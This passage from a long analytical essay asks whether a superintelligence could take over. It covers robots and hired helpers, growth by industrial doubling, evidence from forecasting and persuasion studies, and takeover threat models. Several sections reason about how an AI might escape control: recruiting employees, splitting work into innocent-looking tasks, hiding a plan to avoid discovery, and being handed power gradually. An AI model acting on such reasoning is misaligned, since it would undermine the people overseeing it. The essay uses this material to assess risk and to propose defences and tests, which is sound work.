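This kind of control is better for breaking things than building them. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing how fast they spun. No program could have made those centrifuges build anything. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by working the switches manually.

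An AI could hire companies to make things and run experiments. Firms will synthesise DNA, test chemicals, cut metal parts or assemble circuit boards for customers who never visit. GPT-5 has directed experiments in a robotic laboratory. An AI would need only money and an account, or a person willing to place the orders. But the firms would work at their usual speed, and some check who their customers are and what they are ordering.

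Robots are more numerous than ever but much less versatile than people. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). That is roughly one for every 700 of the world's about 3.6 billion workers. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 percent of them in China. Most industrial robots repeat a single task such as welding, so an AI that took over a car plant would mainly gain the ability to make cars.

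Service robots work outside factories. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a copy of another release from the federation, reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods.

Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, but they are still rare. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025. The federation's release describes these as intended for commercial work rather than research or entertainment, but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many had gone to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, she said carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of them in their plants.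 The robots that are put to work often need a person to operate them remotely.

### People as hands

For now, people can do a far wider range of physical tasks than any machine an AI could control. They can open doors, repair a pump they have never seen and travel where they are needed. An AI could pay people to act for it, and experiments suggest that it could also be good at persuading them. Most employees already follow instructions that arrive on a screen, and many rarely meet the person who sends them.

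Unlike robots, human helpers ask what the work is for, talk to their friends, and sometimes call the police. If a plan depended on a hundred people keeping quiet, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of talking, the chance that nobody talked would be about 37 percent. Splitting the work into innocent-looking jobs would help, as in Yudkowsky's example of a stranger who mixes vials without knowing what they contain.

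Helpers also need skill. The best evidence on whether AI advice can replace that skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

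AI made no significant difference to the main result. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the others to finish. At the success rates they found, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

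Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average. The share who reached a given step was higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Much of the models' advice was poor, so this result doesn't prove that good advice is useless without skilled hands. In the task that required assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, a mistake a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make. However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching somebody do it.

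The models gave much better instructions for growing cells. The AI group succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the others, and finished about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. So clear instructions may help even a beginner. The trial also doesn't show how an AI would do with professional technicians, who already have the skills the students lacked and whom anyone with enough money can hire.

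### The missing data on touch

A superintelligence with capable robots wouldn't need to hire people. Today's robots have motors that are good enough for a lot of work, but nobody yet knows how to make them handle unfamiliar objects as reliably as a person can.

One reason is a shortage of training data for robots. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to go through the data used to train a model on text and images. Robots need video combined with a record of the robot's movements, and the largest such dataset collected by remote control held about one year's worth.

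Simulations and video are imperfect substitutes for data from real robots. Simulations work well for teaching robots to walk or fly, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny changes of shape, which are very hard to simulate. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but no one can yet extract precise finger movements from it.

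Goldberg thinks the best source of data is robots that already do commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, recorded 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. But this data mainly teaches a robot to handle parcels, and companies won't buy general-purpose robots until those robots work.

Data collection has sped up since then. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data, or over eleven years of continuous recording, in less than a year. At a constant rate, it would take almost 9,000 years to reach Goldberg's figure, but if the amount collected doubled every year, it would take about thirteen. A fleet of 100,000 robots recording day and night would need one year.

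The 100,000 years is also an estimate of how much data today's learning methods might need. Children learn to tie their shoes after a few years of handling things. A superintelligence that learned as efficiently as a child could need only a tiny fraction of the 100,000 years, and its copies could all share what one learned.

Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. Programs learned to recognise speech and images from recordings, and engineers had spent decades working out how to capture sound and pictures so that people elsewhere could understand them. There is no established way to record touch or play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin alone, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their humanoids largely on video, which doesn't capture what these receptors sense.

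He illustrates the point with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

She did eventually light the match, which suggests that touch makes this task much easier but isn't essential. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, though. Binder (2026) makes a similar argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and people with simple hook prostheses, which have no sense of touch, can farm and weld. He concludes that robots have mainly lacked a good enough mind to control them.

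Brooks, whose own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the gap in robots' abilities "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but neither task needs much force or precision. Brooks is probably right that video alone won't be enough for the hardest manual work, but a lot of factory work is simpler, and engineers can redesign production lines to suit clumsy machines. Researchers at MIT have also begun to record touch with a sensor-equipped robot hand that copies the movements of a person's hand beside it.

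### Ten doublings

Once robots can build robots, their number could grow exponentially, and a thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings.

The size of a thousandfold increase in robots depends on the starting point. A thousand times the 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 is 7 million, about as many machines as the world's vehicle makers produce in a month. A thousand times today's number of industrial robots is 5 billion, more than the number of people with jobs. If each of those 5 billion robots drew 500 watts on average, together they would use about 70 percent of the electricity the world now generates, not counting the electricity used by the factories that built them.

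Small industries can also grow very fast for a while by taking materials and workers from larger ones. Bank of America expects shipments of humanoid robots to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, which would be nearly four doublings in four years. Industry as a whole can't grow this way, because it has nothing larger to draw on.

Binder estimates how fast the whole of industry could grow. He uses American government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the buildings and equipment each one used. He then assumes that robots and computer chips, which the economy can also make, replace every worker, and calculates that such an economy could double about once a year at its fastest. This rate hardly changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, since they are a small part of total output.

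An economy that could manufacture its workers would grow much faster than today's, mainly because it could reinvest more of its output. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is also little point today in building more factories than the available workers can staff, a limit that wouldn't apply if workers could be manufactured.

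Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, call this an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

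| Scenario | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots at their 2025 growth rate | 8 years | 80 years | Factories keep buying robots as they do now |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Up to 20 years | Electricity from solar and nuclear power at today's costs |
| Automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months | 17 years | People consume the other half |
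| Automated economy at its maximum rate | About 1 year | About 10 years | Robots do all the work, with the methods of 2017 |
| Weekly doubling | 1 week | 10 weeks | Factories that copy themselves far faster than any existing one |

The middle three rows are Binder's estimates. Construction delays would lengthen his maximum-rate estimate, but he still puts the doubling time well under two years. His figures are also for an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four.

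A weekly doubling time would require a completely different kind of factory. Engineers usually allow concrete four weeks to reach its design strength, so a factory built on concrete would have to double several times before its foundations were ready. Some bacteria copy themselves in twenty minutes, which shows that physics allows much faster growth, but they live on food that already contains most of what they need. Weekly doubling therefore depends on molecular machines that nobody has built, and a superintelligence would need slower laboratories and factories to develop them.

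Binder's own estimate depends most on the assumption that robots can do every job in the industrial economy. He argues that an AI able to do every kind of remote office work would have the skills to control a robot. Brooks doubts this, because office work doesn't teach what it feels like when a tool slips.

Binder has a good answer if only a few tasks are hard to automate. Suppose people still had to do one task in twenty. Workers could move to those tasks from all the others, so production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That is a little over four doublings, which would leave about four years at his fastest rate to automate the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in three, growth would stall once production had tripled.

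He is less convincing about specialised equipment. He assumes every industry can expand at the same pace, but only a few companies make the machines that produce advanced chips, and their suppliers are just as specialised. An automated economy would have to copy all of them. Mineral shortages look less serious, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output and even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly.

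A superintelligence would control these robots only if their owners put it in charge of them or it took them over.

### Giving a person and an AI the same robot

Researchers could test the disagreement between Brooks and Binder now by giving an experienced operator remote control of a robot and a set of unfamiliar tasks, then letting an AI try the same tasks with the same robot. If the operator succeeded and the AI failed, the robot's hands would be good enough and the AI's control would be the problem. If both failed, the robot would probably need better hands or a better sense of touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson has proposed fifteen suitable tasks that an eight-year-old can do, including hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

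A new version of the novice trial could separate the effects of bad advice from those of poor manual skill. It would include beginners and trained technicians, and half of each group would have a current AI that could watch them through a camera and correct them as they worked. The tasks would be harmless and ones that more people can finish. If beginners with AI did as well as technicians without it, a superintelligence could find capable helpers almost anywhere.

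The most useful measurement of growth would come from a factory that makes robots. Its owners could report how long it takes to produce enough equipment for a second factory of the same size, and how much of the work people still do, including at its suppliers. If people still did a fifth of the work, output could grow only about fivefold before the factories ran short of workers.

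## How much advantage would it have over people?

A superintelligence trying to cure a disease would need a treatment that works, and being much better than human doctors wouldn't guarantee that it found one. To take control of factories or governments, it would only have to outperform whoever tried to stop it. Limits on prediction, data and instruments hold back both sides in a conflict, so they don't automatically protect the weaker one.

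A small advantage can be enough to win if the contest repeats. Suppose an AI wins 52 percent of its even-money bets against a human trader. After 1,000 one-dollar bets it has about a 90 percent chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 it is almost certain to be ahead. But if everything depended on a single bet, it would lose 48 percent of the time. An AI with a slight advantage would therefore need many chances and the ability to survive its losses.

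### Chess without a queen

Chess players can measure how far skill makes up for missing resources. The psychologist Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best engines have ratings above 3600. If the two scales are comparable, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against such an engine.

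A chess engine can start with fewer pieces to even the odds against a person. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have given the advantage back to people. Engines have since improved enough to give top players a handicap worth about 2.4 pawns. A knight is worth about three pawns, and in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in games that Komodo started without a knight.

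The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero now has versions trained specially for games in which it starts with a piece missing. Without one knight, it has beaten grandmasters in fast games. Without its queen, which is worth eight or nine pawns, it still beats many strong amateurs and some masters when each side has only a few minutes. With more time to think, a master usually wins.

A perfect opponent would beat Leela every time if Leela started without its queen. Leela wins because people make mistakes, and it has been trained to create complicated positions in which they make more. So a superintelligence might defeat people from a starting position that looks hopeless, especially if they had to react quickly. But resources still matter, because an engine that nobody can beat in an equal game starts losing to good players once it gives up enough pieces.

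It is hard to say how many pieces a superintelligence would be missing in a conflict with humanity, and such a conflict differs from chess in other ways too. Mind Matters (2021) reported that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games very unusual. In chess and Go, both players can see every piece, but an AI in a real conflict might not know who was watching it or which computers had hidden safeguards. It also couldn't practise the conflict millions of times, as game programs practise their games.

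A chess player can gain a piece only by promoting a pawn, but an AI in a conflict with people could earn money or copy itself. The people could call in allies, cut off the electricity or use AI systems of their own.

### Barak and Edelman's two companies

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI could far outperform today's people in many fields. But they think it is misleading to compare a hostile AI with people who have no AI tools, because it would face future people who had powerful ones.

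Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in this sense, because somebody can check the design before anyone builds the bridge. Setting a company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman imagine one company with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and a rival run entirely by AI. They doubt that the rival would have much of an advantage.

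Their argument is roughly this:

1. To take over the world, an AI would have to plan across years and through the actions of many people and organisations.
2. The further ahead anyone looks, the less accurate forecasts become, until the best analysis does no better than a rule of thumb.
3. At that distance, extra intelligence is of little use to a planner.
4. People can use AI for the shorter tasks on which intelligence helps most, such as engineering and computer security.
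5. An AI with its own long-term plans would therefore have no decisive advantage over people with such tools.

Barak and Edelman think strange strategies that nobody can explain in simpler terms rarely work outside games, because the world keeps changing in ways no plan covers. A chess engine can justify giving up its queen by examining every reply its opponent could make. If an AI chief executive proposed an equally strange strategy, the board would have to follow it blindly for years.

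They also expect long-term planning to be hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a project has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner finishes a ten-step project about 60 percent of the time but a hundred-step one less than 1 percent of the time, so it would seldom find out what success on the longer project looks like. METR's measurements show that AI systems have since learned to do much longer computer tasks, but the systems can check their progress on many of those tasks as they go.

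#### Swedish chief executives

Barak and Edelman cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that long-term jobs depend less on intelligence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, compared with 0.85 for the heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors, so companies had a strong reason to look for the best people. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent if leadership depended mainly on fast, accurate thinking.

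The same data contains evidence against them. Swedish men who headed companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, and scores rose with the size of the company. AI Impacts adds that companies may accept a somewhat lower score in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma, a trade-off an AI might not have to make. The data also covers only humans, so it is weak evidence about an intelligence far outside the human range.

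AI Impacts accepts that each extra bit of intelligence may help less when a system is unpredictable, but points out that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself difficult. It thinks Barak and Edelman show that the advantage could be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

The second premise is well supported, but the third doesn't follow if the planner can correct course along the way, as the Apollo crews did. An AI could pursue things useful in almost any future, such as money, computing power and people's trust, and an advantage in each short step could add up to a large long-term advantage.

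It is also uncertain whether people with AI tools could keep up. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. People could still do well with AI tools doing nearly all the work, but only if those tools continued to serve their interests.

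### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, turned a similar view into testable predictions. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to remain a tool that people control. In the wording that readers quoted on their site, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

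A fair test of either prediction therefore has to compare AI with trained people, preferably working in teams and with some software to help them. If the AI only matched them, that would not refute the prediction. The persuasion test also needs a request that goes against the other person's interests.

*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that games give people the wrong idea about AI, because speed rarely helps much outside such narrow settings. This claim matters for both forecasting and persuasion.

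### What the forecasting contests test

Some human events are hard for everyone to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children or their families when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on more than 4,000 families, with thousands of facts about each, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

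The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine-learning methods.

This is good evidence that more complicated calculation can't make up for missing information. It doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because no trained forecasters competed against the programs and none of the questions was about geopolitics. The methods also predate modern language models, which could read interviews or follow the news about a family's town.

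*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 forecasting questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so no model could have read the answers. At the time, expert forecasters did better than the best language model. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

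AI may have caught up sooner than that. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was level with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The forecasting prediction may soon prove false, but the results so far show AI matching skilled people rather than meaningfully outperforming them. The Cup's questions also covered more than geopolitics, including the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a ship, according to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške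 napovedovalce*.

A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI companies in these tournaments, doesn't claim more than that either. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares the tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, and that its great advantage is the amount of research it can do. It can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board.

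Planning would also require a different kind of forecast, one that predicts what would happen after each possible action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, though they were working on a better test.

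#### How much better could a forecaster get?

The blog Astral Codex Ten makes three guesses at how far forecasting could improve, each based on a different past improvement. They use a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. The last column assumes that a prediction market gives an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happens.

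| If the best possible AI improved on people by as much as... | Its score | Its average forecast for the event |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets improved on simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| A leading forecasting team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines improved on the best players | 85 | 62% |

The blog warns that these numbers come from very rough calculations, some made with AI. But they show how a forecaster could be far better than any person and still be uncertain about most things. A few percentage points could be worth a great deal to someone who placed thousands of bets, but would be worth much less to an AI whose plan depended on one election.

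### Persuasion in 19,000 conversations

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026 and since revised). It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

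The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public to identify the best persuaders, and recruited professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a later experiment after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

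| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from.

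In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

#### Speed rather than insight

The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

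These systems therefore had no measurable advantage over the best debaters when both worked at the same pace. They won by producing much more material, just as AI forecasters benefit from reading much more. Speed matters in persuasion, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest about activities outside games. A superintelligence might also choose its words better, but we can't tell from these experiments how much that would help.

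Five to ten months after conversations about policy, the AI's effect on participants had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about giving to Save the Children, about four and a half months after those conversations.

#### Acting against one's own interest

The experiments show that AI can beat trained people at persuasion in text, which many sceptics doubted. Barak and Edelman, for example, suspected that intelligence helps little with social manipulation, and compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. But the experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the interests of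 someone who cares about children. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text.

An AI that wanted to escape control might need an employee to break a rule and risk their job. To judge the limit of persuasion, AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have done to one another, and it suspects the limit is fairly low. But the AI could approach many people. Suppose 2 percent of employees would agree to help, and 5 percent of the rest would report the approach. After approaching 100 employees separately, the AI would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one helper, but also a more than 99 percent chance of being reported. The harm persuasion could do therefore depends on what one helper can do alone and what happens after a report.

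### Would limits make AI less dangerous?

A limit on intelligence would offer little protection if the danger came from the number of AI systems. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks readers to imagine AI systems only about as capable as skilled people. Training the first such system would take so much computing power that its developers could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

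Karnofsky argues that if those copies wanted to defeat humanity, they could work together like the population of a large country. Even without minds beyond human understanding, they could make money, find security flaws, recruit human helpers and build a base that people couldn't easily shut down.

Karnofsky's estimate depends on how much computing power it would take to train and run such a system, and both amounts can change. The copies would also have to share an aim and coordinate without anyone noticing. He disagrees with Barak and Edelman mainly on this point. They expect people to defend themselves with AI tools, while he worries about a world in which those tools are copies of the same hostile system. If people's AI systems remained loyal, hundreds of millions of them could be working on defence.

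#### Luuk's chain of conditions

Slow experiments and limited physical reach would still hold back a population of human-level AIs. Luuk, who modelled how much better choices speed up a search, has also listed the conditions for a fast AI catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
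3. If it lacks some, it gets it quickly.
4. It quickly uses its knowledge to gain control of something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

There are three routes through this chain.

| Route | What the AI has to do | What could stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | Get past the controls on a dangerous system that already exists | Approval by several people, physical keys |
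| Digital | Learn by trial and error at computer speed, then take control through networks | Approval outside the network, strict limits on each account |
| Physical | Invent and test a new weapon or machine | Experiments |

Luuk thinks the physical route usually can't be fast, because the AI would have to wait for experiments. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The digital and ready-made routes could be fast, so he wants people to add physical steps to them. For example, a critical system might require two people to approve a change on separate equipment.

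Luuk considers the objection that a superintelligence could persuade people to let it past such controls. He replies that persuading one person shouldn't be enough to gain critical authority. A harder objection is that every complicated system may contain a flaw that a superintelligence could find. Luuk accepts that if this were true, controls would ultimately be futile and safety would depend on the AI's goals. But he argues that it doesn't follow from superintelligence alone, since the AI would also need the information and access to use the flaw before anyone could react.

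A chain of conditions can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. Four independent conditions, each with a 50 percent chance, would all hold about 6 percent of the time. But an AI good enough to acquire knowledge quickly would probably also be good at gaining control, so the chances aren't independent. The three routes also give it more than one way to succeed. Luuk doesn't attach probabilities to his conditions, and he says they are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary.

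#### Time to respond

Slow physical steps, such as building factories or testing weapons, can give people time to notice an AI's plan and stop it. If people had a 5 percent chance of discovering the plan each week, a three-week plan would stay secret about 86 percent of the time, but a thirty-week plan only about 21 percent.

However, the chance of discovery also depends on the AI. If it hid its work well enough that people had only a 0.5 percent chance of discovering it each week, the thirty-week plan would also stay secret about 86 percent of the time. It might not need to hide its work at all. People could give a helpful AI control of laboratories, power stations and robot factories because it ran them well, and learn only years later that it had other goals. Luuk's model allows for this kind of slow misuse, but his conditions are about fast catastrophes.

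A delay also has to be long enough for institutions to act. A government that needs three years to pass a law gains little from an extra six months, though an engineer who can disconnect a data centre may need only an hour. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan similarly linked the usefulness of normal policy tools to whether AI transforms the world within a year or two or takes much longer.

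Limits on what intelligence can do therefore reduce the danger of a sudden takeover that depends on new physical technology. They offer much less protection against attacks through existing computer networks, or against an AI that people gradually hand power to.

### Finding the handicap

Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting requires a contest between AI systems and teams of professional forecasters with ordinary software, using only geopolitical questions. The organisers could ask about events one month, six months and two years away. If Barak and Edelman are right, any lead the AI had would shrink for more distant events. Half of the questions should be conditional, because a planner needs to know the effects of its own actions.

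To test persuasion, researchers could give volunteers a secret code and a cash reward for keeping it secret. An AI and trained negotiators with their own software would each try to persuade them to reveal it. The volunteers would know in advance that someone was going to try. The researchers could vary the reward from £5 to £500 to see how quickly the persuaders' success rate fell as the reward rose.

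The closest equivalent to chess odds would be a contest over a simulated company on an isolated network. An AI would try to take control of the company while a team of people with their own AI tools tried to stop it. Researchers would vary the attacker's money, computing power and access, and the defenders' time, to find the point at which the AI won half of the games. If more capable AIs could win with fewer and fewer resources, even against defenders with equally capable tools, limits on access would be a weak defence. If they all began to fail at about the same point, people would know which resources to keep out of an AI's reach.
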